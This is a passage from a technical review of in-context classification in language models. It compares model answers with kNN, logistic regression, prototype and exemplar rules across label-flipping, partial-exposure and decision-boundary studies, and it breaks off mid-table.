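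The other classifier is logistic regression, which stands in for gradient descent. Its inputs are TF-IDF scores instead of the Sentence-BERT vectors. These scores are word counts weighted to give rare words more influence. When there is only one example, logistic regression predicts that example's label, as kNN does. Neither classifier uses the language model's own representations, so the comparison covers the whole process of turning text into a label.

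The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini with ten examples. Kappa measures how often two classifiers give the same answer, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Dataset | kNN accuracy | Logistic regression accuracy | GPT-4o-mini accuracy | Kappa with kNN, 50 items | Kappa with kNN, all items | Kappa with logistic regression, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
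| AG News (4 topics) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| News Category (10 topics) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| AuTexTification (human or machine-written) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive or not) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| SST-2 (film review sentiment) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| SemEval-2019 (4 sentiment labels) | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

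### Equal accuracy without equal answers

Cohen's kappa compares how often two classifiers agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on how often each classifier uses each label. Suppose classifiers A and B sort 100 texts like this:

| | B answers "human" | B answers "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| A answers "human" | 30 | 20 |
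| A answers "machine" | 20 | 30 |

They agree on 60 of the 100 texts. Each assigns the two labels equally often, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still give different answers. Both classifiers here could be 60% accurate, for example if both are right on 40 of the 100 texts, both are wrong on 20, and each is right alone on another 20. But two classifiers with 60% accuracy could also agree on all 100 texts, which would make kappa 1, or on only 20, which would make kappa −0.6. On AuTexTification, kNN and GPT-4o-mini have almost the same accuracy, but their agreement is barely above chance.

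The raw percentage of matching answers can be misleading too. On Implicit Prompts, GPT-4o-mini and kNN give the same answer for about 93% of items, yet kappa is only 0.33. Both label nearly every item offensive, so they would agree on most items even if their answers were unrelated.

Kappa corrects for how often each label appears, but not for accuracy. Two classifiers that are 88% and 89% accurate must agree on at least 77% of items, and with four equally common labels that already makes kappa about 0.69. The observed 0.87 on AG News is still informative, because it implies that both are wrong on at least six items in every hundred, compared with about one if their errors were unrelated. On SST-2, the two classifiers' accuracies would give a kappa of about 0.37 if their errors were unrelated, not far below the observed 0.44. Most of the agreement there comes from both being right, which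 is little evidence that GPT-4o-mini works like kNN.

Many of the prompts also don't help distinguish between rules. For 49% of the AG News items, all ten demonstrations had the same label, so any rule that uses only the demonstrations would give that label. GPT-4o-mini gave it 99.4% of the time. On the other AG News items, GPT-4o-mini agreed with kNN 82% of the time.

Prompts whose demonstrations all have the same label are more revealing when the model gives a different label, because a rule built from the demonstrations alone could never do this. GPT-4o-mini gave a different label on about 13% of such prompts in SST-2, and Qwen did so on 64% of them in Implicit Prompts.

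### Is kNN really the closer match?

The differences in kappa are too small to support Narnoli and Surdeanu's conclusion that in-context learning is closer to kNN than to logistic regression, which they take as evidence that attention behaves more like kNN than like gradient descent. With 10 examples, GPT-4o-mini's average kappa over the six datasets is 0.49 with kNN and 0.48 with logistic regression. With 20 examples, Llama's average is higher with logistic regression (0.61) than with kNN (0.56). On SemEval-2019, logistic regression is the closer match for all three models with both 10 and 20 examples. These values come from 50 items per dataset, and the News Category row shows how much they can change with a larger sample.

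The two classifiers also receive different information. kNN votes over examples chosen with Sentence-BERT, while logistic regression learns from the word counts of a few short texts. A small advantage for kNN could reflect better features rather than a better learning rule. According to the paper, a non-linear classifier trained by gradient descent might match the language models more closely.

The study didn't test a prototype classifier, and its prompts would be poorly suited to testing one. If the retrieved examples all lie at squared distance t from the query, in unrelated directions, then the average of the n(c) examples from class c lies at squared distance t/n(c), because averaging cancels much of the scatter. The class with the most examples therefore has the closest prototype. An exemplar rule picks the same class, since every example contributes the same similarity. Retrieval by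 similarity thus pushes both rules towards the majority vote. Real examples are not all equally distant, so the rules would sometimes differ, but randomly chosen demonstrations would separate them much better.

### Relevance and falling back on pretrained knowledge

To explain why agreement varies, Narnoli and Surdeanu had a person judge whether each retrieved example was relevant to the query and task, for 50 queries per dataset. A second person judged a small sample and agreed fairly well with the first (kappa about 0.7). With 20 examples per query, 70% were relevant on AG News but only 15% on SemEval-2019. Across the six datasets, GPT-4o-mini tended to agree more with kNN when average relevance was higher (r = 0.795 between average relevance and kappa).

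They infer that language models rely on the examples when these are relevant and otherwise use knowledge stored in the weights during training ("parametric memory"). This would explain why GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on SST-2 is 92% and kNN's is 72%. kNN can copy the wrong label when two reviews are similar because both discuss acting, but only one is favourable. A model that can tell praise from criticism can ignore that label.

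The explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weak support for it. The correlation is based on six data points, so the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about −0.05 to 0.98. It is also the highest of nine correlations with kNN, covering three models and three numbers of examples. The other eight range from 0.32 to 0.73.

Relevance is also hard to separate from kNN's accuracy. Relevant examples tend to have the correct label for the input, which makes kNN accurate, and two accurate classifiers necessarily agree often. Across the same six datasets, the kappa between GPT-4o-mini and kNN has a correlation of about 0.83 with kNN's accuracy, slightly higher than its correlation with relevance. High agreement could therefore just reflect that both methods do well on news topics.

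The paper acknowledges that it hasn't shown a causal link. It proposes comparing good and bad examples for the same model and dataset, and reports a small experiment as a step towards this. For 50 items per dataset, the experiment compares the answers each model gave when shown ten poor examples with those it gave when shown none. The paper describes the agreement as mostly substantial to near-perfect, but only seven of the 18 kappa values exceed 0.6. GPT-4o-mini's values range from 0.13 on SemEval-2019 to 0.98 on News Category.

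There is also no comparison between answers given with good examples and answers given with none. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on SST-2 is 92% with 1, 10, 20 or 30 examples, so the examples may never have mattered much there. The model might always combine two sources of information, in proportions that depend on the task, rather than switch between them as "falling back" suggests.

### Prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples

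Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, favour the explanation that thousands of demonstrations help a model by giving it a better chance of finding an example close to the query, rather than by letting it learn a good boundary between the classes. They tested models of about 7 billion parameters on five classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels. Increasing the number of random demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama 2 by an average of 36.8 percentage points.

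Bertsch and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of long prompts comes from retrieving relevant examples when the model processes the query, and little from relating distant examples to one another. Their main evidence is an experiment that restricted attention. They divided the demonstrations into blocks and let each demonstration attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the block at the start of the prompt. The query could still attend to every demonstration. On Banking-77, a dataset of customer questions with 77 labels, blocks of 50 examples recovered 95% of the accuracy of ordinary attention.

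Results from retrieval outside the model support the same conclusion. On Banking-77, the original short-context Llama 2 reached 93% accuracy when a keyword search chose the demonstrations, while the long-context version reached 88% with random ones. The advantage of choosing demonstrations for each query shrank from 51.5 points with one demonstration to 4.9 with 1,500, presumably because a large random set already contains similar ones.

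However, the block experiment doesn't rule out prototypes, because an attention head at the query could average all the examples of each class without any communication between distant demonstrations. The experiment is better evidence of where the model combines the examples than of how much weight the closest ones receive. When there are many labels, more demonstrations also help simply by covering more of them. With 77 equally common labels, 100 random examples leave about 27% of the labels unseen.

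Two results from the same study cast doubt on describing in-context classification as any rule applied to fixed sentence vectors. Accuracy fell almost to zero with blocks of fewer than ten examples, so a demonstration's vector seems to become useful only when it reflects some of the demonstrations around it. On another dataset, sorting 1,169 demonstrations by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points, although reordering fixed vectors would not change their averages or nearest neighbours.

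Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested the role of similar examples more directly. They removed either the most similar or the least similar tenth of the demonstrations. Removing the most similar ones hurt classification more, while for mathematics and summarisation it made little difference which ones they removed. The pattern remained when they replaced the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, so missing labels alone don't explain the effect.

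These results count against the idea that all demonstrations matter equally, but a prototype rule could produce them too. Suppose a prompt has ten examples for each of 77 labels. The most similar tenth is 77 examples, which may include all ten from the correct class. Removing those ten would leave the class without a prototype, and replacing them with dissimilar examples would move its prototype away from the query. Two large classes would make a better test, since removing the few closest examples would hardly change either prototype.

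More recent work found less steady gains. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that performance changes unevenly between 0 and 1,024 examples and sometimes falls. Qwen2.5-7B did best on most tasks with 256 to 512 examples, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 50% and 60% on a grammar task almost regardless of the number of examples. Zou and colleagues had also found that several models got worse beyond about 32,000 tokens of context. These results show that adding examples doesn't always help, though one would expect it to if a model searched them perfectly for a close match. They don't settle which rule the models follow.

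### Labels that contradict their usual meaning

Flipping the labels in the prompt directly tests whether a model classifies using the demonstrations alone. If every positive review is labelled "negative" and vice versa, a classifier built only from the demonstrations should reverse all its answers. Its accuracy, measured against the normal labels, would then fall from 90% to 10%, for example.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested models on demonstrations with flipped labels, using 16 examples per class. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. A rule based only on the demonstrations would give 9.7%, so the model mostly, but not fully, followed the flipped labels. Smaller models often stayed at or above 50%. The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no relevant meaning. Large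 models lost little accuracy, much less than small ones did. They concluded that the ability to override label meanings emerges with scale.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found a more gradual pattern when they measured probabilities as well as answers and tested every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt. Several models predicted flipped labels better than chance, but they remained less certain than with normal labels, and adding examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. The models learned arbitrary labels such as A and B more slowly than normal labels but faster than flipped ones. Given private messages between two of the researchers, nearly all the models also learned to identify the author better than chance, a task they could not have learned in training.

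Whether small models can follow flipped labels is disputed. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot. On SST-2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 92.5% accurate with eight normal demonstrations and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. A classifier that followed only the demonstrations would have scored 7.5% with the flipped ones. But the model was still shifting towards the flipped labels as the number of examples rose from one to eight, and the prompt also told it to classify the sentiment, which conflicts with the flipped examples. The paper's claim that these models never override label meanings relies on a measure that is always zero, because an answer can't match both the true label and its opposite.

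Other experiments suggest that the limit is not absolute. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) finds that a model can learn to follow flipped labels for financial sentiment, though it needs many more examples than to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models, including two with just over a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on some tasks.

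*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) offers the most useful way to reconcile these results. It measures the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that fits the demonstrations minus that of the other label. The demonstrations and the meaning of the words favour the same answer when labels are normal and opposite answers when labels are flipped. Half the sum of the two margins is therefore the part that follows the demonstrations, and half the difference is the part that follows word meaning. The paper applies this method to four sizes of Qwen3 base model, with twelve demonstrations per prompt.

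| Parameters | Margin, normal labels | Margin, flipped labels | Part following demonstrations | Part following meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The influences of the demonstrations and of word meaning both grow with model size, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster. This explains how larger models can follow flipped labels better even though word meaning influences them more. It also weakens the case for a sudden new ability, since a small change in the balance can switch the average answer from following word meaning to following the demonstrations. The smallest model does use the demonstrations, but their influence and that of word meaning almost cancel.

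Training also affects how much models rely on the demonstrations relative to meaning. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, made models worse at following flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored this ability by further training models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels. In the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, Gao and Gao measured 7.30 for the demonstrations and 6.75 for meaning. The ratio is almost the same as in the base model, so instruction tuning doesn't always shift a model towards meaning.

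### When the demonstrated labels win

The demonstrations can also outweigh word meaning. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave base models eight descriptions all labelled "cat", then a description of a dog. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters preferred "dog" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the prompt contained both labels equally often. A rule built from the demonstrations would also always output "cat". With a mixture of five nonsense labels instead, the models gave those labels 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%.

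This seems to conflict with the results on SST-2, where GPT-4o-mini sometimes gave a label absent from all ten examples. The format probably accounts for much of the difference. The prompt that Narnoli and Surdeanu show lists the possible answers, and GPT-4o-mini is a chat model, whereas Liu's main experiments used base models, which continue a text. Putting the examples in a chat format substantially reduced the effect in one instruction-tuned Llama model, but not consistently across model families.

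For ordinary tasks, then, a simple classifier needs at least one more ingredient to describe a language model. Researchers could fit the model's logit gap as

β × (the rule's gap) + γ × (the model's gap without demonstrations).

With γ = 0, the combined formula becomes the kind of fit that Xiong and colleagues used for their activation-defined labels, which have little prior meaning for the second term to capture. On SST-2, the γ term might account for most of the answers. Including this term would allow a fairer comparison between prototypes, stored examples and kNN, because none would have to fit the effects of what the model had learned before it read the prompt.

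Even this may be too simple, because label words also seem to change how strongly the demonstrations count. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations is 3.90 with meaningful words. With invented or arbitrary labels, where the demonstrations are the only evidence of what the labels mean, the whole margin is about 1.9 to 2.4. A fit would therefore need a separate β for each set of label words. It would also need testing on larger models, since the experiments by Krishna Kumar, Liu, and Gao and Gao used models with at most 12 billion parameters.

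## Test items designed to tell prototypes, stored examples and rules apart

The clearest evidence of whether a model classifies by prototypes, stored examples or rules comes from items to which these methods assign different labels. Such items are rare in ordinary data, so researchers design categories that contain them. Psychologists have done this for decades and have found that a test that seems decisive can still fail to distinguish two of the methods.

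### Two exceptions among fourteen words

In 1998 Smith and Minda had people sort 14 nonsense words, such as "gafuzi", into two categories, with feedback after every answer. Each of the six positions in a word could hold one of two letters, so each word can be written as a string of 0s and 1s.

| Category | Typical words | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000000, 100000, 010000, 001000, 000010, 000001 | 111101 |
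| 2 | 111111, 011111, 101111, 110111, 111011, 111110 | 000100 |

The exception in category 1, 111101, shares five of its six letters with 111111, the prototype of category 2, so a prototype model puts it in the wrong category. Giving some letters more weight doesn't fix this, because the fifth letter would have to outweigh the other five together, and the model would then get 000010 wrong. An exemplar model can get all 14 words right, because each exception matches its own stored copy exactly.

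Smith and Minda fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to people's answers in ten blocks of 56 trials. The prototype model fitted better for about the first five blocks, and the exemplar model after that. They concluded that people start with prototypes and later rely on individual examples. Earlier experiments had favoured exemplar models, but Devraj and colleagues point out that those experiments used only data from the end of learning.

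Devraj and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 people and again found that the exemplar model's advantage grew over time. They also varied the number of exceptions. The exemplar model's advantage was larger with four exceptions than with two, and the two models fitted almost equally well when there were no exceptions.

Exemplar theorists objected that the early advantage of prototypes came from the way Smith and Minda's exemplar model turned similarity into answers. Nosofsky and Zaki made this argument in 2002. In the plain model, the probability of choosing a category is that category's share of the total similarity. Suppose all letters count equally and each mismatching letter multiplies similarity by s. For the exception 111101, the summed similarities are

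S(1) = 1 + 4s⁴ + s⁵ + s⁶

S(2) = s + 5s² + s⁴.

Whatever the value of s, the share of category 1 never falls below about 39%, so this model cannot fit a beginner who puts the exception in the wrong category 80% of the time. A prototype model can do so easily. Nosofsky and Zaki addressed this with the response-scaling exponent γ, which raises both sums to a power. With s = 0.6 and γ = 3, the exemplar model puts the exception in the wrong category 78% of the time and the word 000000 in the right one 98% of the time, which looks just like prototype use.

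The later shift doesn't require a change of strategy either. If γ stays at 3 and the person gets better at telling the words apart, so that s falls from 0.6 to 0.2, correct answers on the exception rise from 22% to 94%. Devraj and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold for models with response scaling, so the trend in the fits seems real. Its implications for memory are less clear, because someone who used stored examples throughout could produce much the same trend.

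A person who follows a simple rule, looking only at the fifth letter, gets 12 of the 14 words right, as many as the prototype model does. Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley proposed in 1994 that people begin with simple rules and memorise the exceptions later, and Smith and Minda's results are also consistent with that proposal.

### Memorisers that seem to learn abstractions first

A similar dispute has started over language models. In 2026 Jian and Manning tracked GPT-2's next-word predictions during training. The predictions began to differ between classes of verbs, such as "give" and "sell" versus "go" and "walk", about 50 training steps before they differed between verbs of the same class. Jian and Manning concluded that the model learns abstractions before the peculiarities of individual words. Their study is about learning in the weights rather than in context, but the inference resembles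 Smith and Minda's.

The simulations in *Exemplars in Disguise*, published in August 2026, show that learners without any abstractions can produce the same order. The simulated language has 71 verbs in two classes and 1,000 possible next words. Each verb prefers 50 of these words. All verbs share some of the 50, verbs of the same class share others, and the rest belong mainly to the single verb. The learner counts next words separately for each verb and never compares verbs. After n observations of a verb, it estimates the probability of a word as

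(count of the word + k) / (n + 1000k).

The larger the number k, the less the learner changes its probabilities after each observation. Every word starts with a probability of 0.1%. After a single observation, the probability of the observed word rises to 50% if k = 0.001 but only to 0.2% if k = 1.

The simulations use Jian and Manning's two criteria. The learner counts as having separated the classes once at least 10% of the verbs are reliably closer to their own class than to the other. It counts as having separated the verbs within a class once their average difference passes a fixed threshold. The researchers tried 108 combinations of word preferences and overlap, and ran each with 50 random seeds.

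With k at 0.1 or less, differences between single verbs appeared first in at least 98% of runs. With k = 1, differences between classes appeared first in 70% of runs and differences between single verbs in 17%. This happened because the test for class differences is relative, so a very small but consistent difference passes it. The test for differences between verbs within a class requires a difference of a fixed size, which a cautious learner takes a long time to reach.

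These learners don't classify anything, and the result doesn't settle what people do with nonsense words, but it makes the exemplar theorists' objection more plausible. In both cases, a learner that stores only individual items looks as if it has learned an abstraction when each observation affects it weakly. In an exemplar classifier, a wide kernel weakens the effect of each observation.

### Transformers trained on category tasks

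Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, gave Smith and Minda's task to a small, six-layer transformer that learns each new task in context. They trained it only on classification tasks that the language model Claude 2 had invented, so unlike a pretrained language model, it never learned from ordinary text. The invented tasks had numerical features, such as judging whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein. They trained the version with six features on nearly 13,000 of these tasks.

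The researchers simulated 50 runs, with enough randomness to match the variability of human answers, and fitted the prototype and exemplar models block by block, as Smith and Minda had. The exemplar model fitted the network better from the second block onwards, and its advantage grew with learning. This advantage did not grow reliably for a control network of the same design trained on artificial tasks with straight boundaries. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern and describes the two strategies as indistinguishable at the start of the task.

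The two networks have the same architecture, so the difference in their tendency to learn exceptions must come from their training tasks. Training only on classes with a straight boundary between them never requires a network to remember an exception. The result suggests that transformers have no fixed preference for averages or for stored examples, so we can't infer from these networks what a model trained on ordinary text will do.

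The 2024 paper also tested Claude 2 by describing each past trial in the prompt and asking for the category of the next word. Over 120 runs, its answers were entirely exemplar-like after the second block. This seems to conflict with Xiong and colleagues' finding that a prototype rule describes language models best, but the task makes copying very easy. The same 14 words repeat, so the prompt soon contains the current word next to its correct category. A model that finds and copies that category gets the exceptions right, which a prototype model cannot do.

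Words that the model had not seen would be a better test, but this design has no good ones near the exceptions. Every unseen word that differs by one letter from the exception 111101 also differs by one letter from a typical word in the other category.

### The partial-exposure test

A design with two features and a missing combination tests generalisation to an item that never appears in the prompt. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used it on both small transformers and pretrained language models. In general form, the learner sees the combinations AX, AW and BW, and the query is BX. One of the language-model prompts used these items:

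| Item | Label |
|---|---|
| red triangle (AX) | hib |
| red square (AW) | hib |
| blue square (BW) | fep |
| blue triangle (BX) | query |

Colour alone accounts for all the labels, so a learner that looks for the simplest rule answers "fep". The query shares its shape with the red triangle and its colour with the blue square, so according to Chan and colleagues, a learner that compares it with stored examples should choose each label half the time.

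Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) explain in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* why all three demonstrations are necessary. Without the red square, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so neither the rule-based nor the exemplar-based strategy favours one answer. Without the red triangle, no demonstration contains a triangle, and both strategies give "fep" because of the colour. The strategies give different answers only when the learner has seen both shapes and can tell that shape doesn't determine the label.

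Chan and colleagues tested the small transformers with pairs of 32-number vectors in place of colours and shapes. The network always followed the rule when it had learned the labels during training, but it split its answers evenly between the two labels when they came from the 12 examples in its context. They could reverse this by training the network on sequences that rewarded the rule, so the strategy depended on the training data, as it did for the networks trained on Claude's tasks.

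Language models may prefer colour or shape from the start, so Chan and colleagues gave them a control prompt without the red square. They measured how much more often each model followed the predictive feature when the red square was present. A model with 70 billion parameters followed it more often, whether that feature was colour or shape. The increase was smaller for a model with 7 billion parameters, and a model with 1 billion behaved almost exactly as in the control. The researchers conclude that larger language models generalise more by rules.

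The test does not include a prediction for prototypes, but one is easy to calculate. If red is 0 and blue is 1, and square is 0 and triangle is 1, then the average of the two "hib" items is (0, 0.5), the "fep" item is (1, 0), and the query is (1, 1). The squared distance from the query is 1.25 to "hib" and 1 to "fep", so a prototype classifier gives "fep". In the control prompt both distances are 1, so the two labels tie. A prototype classifier therefore predicts the same increase that Chan and colleagues count as evidence of an explicit rule.

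The exemplar rule predicts no such increase. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by s, the control prompt gives both labels the same sum. Adding the red square raises the sum for "hib" by s² and doesn't change the sum for "fep", so "fep" should become slightly less common. The behaviour of the 70-billion-parameter model is decent evidence against a plain exemplar rule, but it doesn't show whether the model used prototypes or a colour rule. An exemplar model that learns to give colour more weight, as many psychological versions do, could also produce the increase.

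Changing how often each item appears would distinguish a model that uses prototypes from one that uses a colour rule. If red triangles make up a fraction f of the "hib" demonstrations, the squared distance to the "hib" average exceeds the squared distance to the "fep" average by (1 − f)². The difference is 0.81 when f = 0.1 and 0.01 when f = 0.9. A model that compares averages should favour "fep" much more strongly when f = 0.1, while a model that uses only a colour rule should be equally confident at both values.

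The language models in this experiment date from 2022. Later tests of larger models have used other designs, and some suggest that the models rely on stored examples. The evidence includes Claude 2's answers on the nonsense words, though copying may explain those, and maps of how models label points in a plane.

### Maps of decision boundaries

When test items are points in a plane, researchers can map the whole decision boundary by having the model label a grid of points. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) did this in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They wrote each example as a pair of numbers followed by a label such as "Foo" or "Bar", then asked for the label of each point on a 50-by-50 grid in a separate prompt. They tested open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

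The examples came from three kinds of task: two clusters that a straight line can separate, a small circle inside a larger one, and two interlocking half-moons. For two classes, the prototype rule's boundary is always a straight line halfway between the class averages, at right angles to the line joining them. This boundary separates the clusters well and the half-moons less well. It hardly separates the circles, because both averages lie near the common centre.

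None of the models produced a smooth boundary, even for the clusters. With 128 examples, their maps were still ragged and broken into patches, and larger models' maps were no smoother. More examples did improve accuracy, and on held-out points Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B improved about as fast as standard classifiers that can draw curved boundaries. Models that can learn the circles cannot be comparing the query with class averages of the printed coordinates. They could still be using averages of internal vectors, since a straight boundary among those vectors can correspond to a curve in the plane.

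The patches don't necessarily mean that the models look up single examples. The maps changed when Zhao and colleagues reordered the same 32 examples or used other label names. They also changed when the researchers stored the model's weights at lower precision, mostly where the model gave both labels a probability of about 50%. A map of labels exaggerates differences in such regions, because a tiny change in the logits can flip a point's label. Plotting the gap between the two logits would be more informative.

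The decision map of a one-nearest-neighbor (1-NN) classifier can also be jagged, but every region in it contains a demonstration with that region's label. Isolated patches without such a demonstration would therefore be evidence against 1-NN, and they would be easy to count.

Newer maps of models' answers look much more like those of nearest-neighbour classifiers. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 twenty classification tasks with points in the plane, including checkerboards, spirals, circles and half-moons. Each prompt had 60 labelled points, and the model labelled a 20-by-20 grid. They compared its majority answers with those of 252 standard classifiers. A Gaussian process matched best, with 91.6% agreement. This method predicts from similarity to all the training points and smooths the result. The one-nearest-neighbour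 rule reached 91.0%, and the best matches for Qwen3-235B also relied on distances to the examples.

The library of classifiers included discriminant analysis. Its linear form is a prototype rule in rescaled space when the classes are equally common. The five closest matches were all Gaussian processes, but this is only modest evidence against prototypes, because any model that solves a checkerboard or spiral task must disagree with a prototype rule. Comparing agreement on only the simple clusters would be fairer.

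The procedure may also have made the maps smoother. Claude labelled many grid points in each reply, so earlier labels could influence later ones. Zhao and colleagues used a separate prompt for each query.

The resemblance to nearest neighbours also disappears when the data have more than two columns. On wider tables of real data, none of the 252 classifiers agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of items. When Garnelo and Czarnecki projected the data to different numbers of columns, Claude's accuracy fell as the number rose, while the accuracy of the eight standard methods stayed level or improved. With about 16 or more columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class. A rule that fits a model's labels for pairs of numbers may therefore not fit its labels for longer rows, let alone for sentences.

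*Scalable In-Context Learning on Tabular Data via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) also maps a decision boundary, for a version of the language model Phi-3 adapted to tables. The boundary is uneven and somewhat like that of a nearest-neighbour classifier, but part of the resemblance may arise because the system retrieves examples for its prompts.

### Two prompts with the same averages

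Moving an outlying example without changing the average of its class can separate prototypes from stored examples more clearly than a whole map. A prototype rule has to give the same answers before and after the move, while a narrow exemplar rule should change its answers near the outlier.

One such design uses two prompts, each with eight "Foo" and eight "Bar" points written as pairs of numbers. The prompts differ in only two of these examples.

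| Examples | Outlier prompt | Control prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Six Foo | (14, 40), (14, 60), (24, 35), (24, 65), (34, 40), (34, 60) | the same |
| Two more Foo | (70, 50), (10, 50) | (40, 80), (40, 20) |
| Eight Bar | (55, 50), (85, 50), (70, 35), (70, 65), (59, 39), (59, 61), (81, 39), (81, 61) | the same |

In both prompts the average of Foo is (28, 50) and the average of Bar is (70, 50). In one prompt, the outlier, a Foo example, lies on Bar's average, in the middle of a ring of Bar examples. The other, the control, rotates the outlier and its partner by 90 degrees around their midpoint. The rotation changes neither Foo's average nor the average squared distance of Foo's examples from it, so a preference for compact classes can't explain a difference in the model's answers between the prompts.

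The query, (69, 48), is close to the outlier but shares no digits with it, so a model can't find the match by comparing digits. The next table gives each class's probability as a percentage, calculated as its share of the summed similarity.

| Rule | Outlier prompt | Control prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Bar | Bar |
| One gradient step on centred data | Bar | Bar |
| "Bar if the first number is above 49" | Bar | Bar |
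| 1-NN | Foo | Bar |
| kNN with k = 3 | Bar | Bar |
| Exemplar, h = 50 | Foo (90%) | Bar (Foo below 1%) |
| Exemplar, h = 2,000 | Bar (Foo 32%) | Bar (Foo 29%) |

The squared distance from the query to Bar's average is 5, and to Foo's it is 1,685. A prototype rule that stretches one axis more than the other would also give Bar, because the query is equally far from both averages on the second axis and much closer to Bar's on the first. The exemplar rule gives Foo in the outlier prompt only if h is below about 107, which means similarity falls to a third within roughly ten units. With a larger h, the rule gives the same label in both prompts, and its probability differs only slightly between them.

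The experimenter should therefore record the gap between the logits of "Foo" and "Bar" rather than only the chosen label. Several precautions would make the difference easier to interpret:

- Shuffle the examples many times and use the same orders for both prompts, with the two changed examples in the same positions.
- Swap the two label names in half of the prompts, since Zhao and colleagues found that the names affect the map.
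- Add queries at increasing distances from the outlier. The distance at which its effect fades gives an estimate of the kernel width.
- Add queries far from all the changed examples. A narrow exemplar rule predicts no difference there, so a large one would point to some other effect of the change.

If the logit gap stays the same across all these queries, the model is not using 1-NN or a narrow exemplar rule. It could still be using prototypes, a gradient step, a threshold or a vote among several neighbours. If the answer moves towards Foo near the outlier, the model can't be relying on averages of the printed numbers alone. The outcome for Claude Opus 4.6 is hard to predict from its maps, because its answers agreed about equally often with 1-NN, which would answer Foo, and with a Gaussian process, which might smooth the outlier away.

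A change towards Foo would not rule out that the model compares averages of its internal vectors, because an exemplar rule can also be a comparison of averages in another space. Researchers could test this by using sentences instead of points and computing a vector for each sentence on its own at some layer. They would then look for two sets of demonstrations that have nearly the same class averages at that layer, where only one set includes a close neighbour of the query with the opposite label. If the model's answer changed between the two sets, a prototype rule on those vectors could not explain the change.

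## Nearest-centroid classifiers run on a model's hidden states

Researchers can also apply the prototype rule themselves to a language model's hidden states, or representations, and ignore the model's own answers. These classifiers are often accurate, sometimes more so than the model itself. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about the classes, arranged around averages. It is much weaker evidence of how the model reaches its own answers, because the researchers do the averaging and comparing.

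### Hidden Calibration

Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, propose a classifier of this kind as a replacement for the model's answer. Their method, Hidden Calibration, has two steps:

1. Build ordinary prompts, each with a few demonstrations and a query whose label the researchers know. Run each prompt through the model and keep the last layer's vector at the last token, from which the model would predict the label. Average these vectors over all prompts whose queries have the same label.
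2. Run the test prompt through the model in the same way, and give its query the label of the nearest average.

The first step used 16 prompts per class, so each average is over whole prompts. The prototype rule in the earlier sections instead averages the demonstrations within the test prompt.

Cho and colleagues tested six models with 1.6 to 34 billion parameters: GPT2-XL, OPT-2.7B, Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Llama 2. The ten datasets included news topics, reviews, tweets, lines of poetry and financial news. They measured performance with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

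The competing methods included calibrations, which shift or rescale the label words' probabilities to remove a bias towards some of them. Another method applied kNN to the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. The table gives average scores over the ten datasets, with four demonstrations per prompt.

| Model | Model's own answer | Best calibration of label words | kNN on whole vocabulary | Hidden Calibration |
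|---|---|---|---|---|
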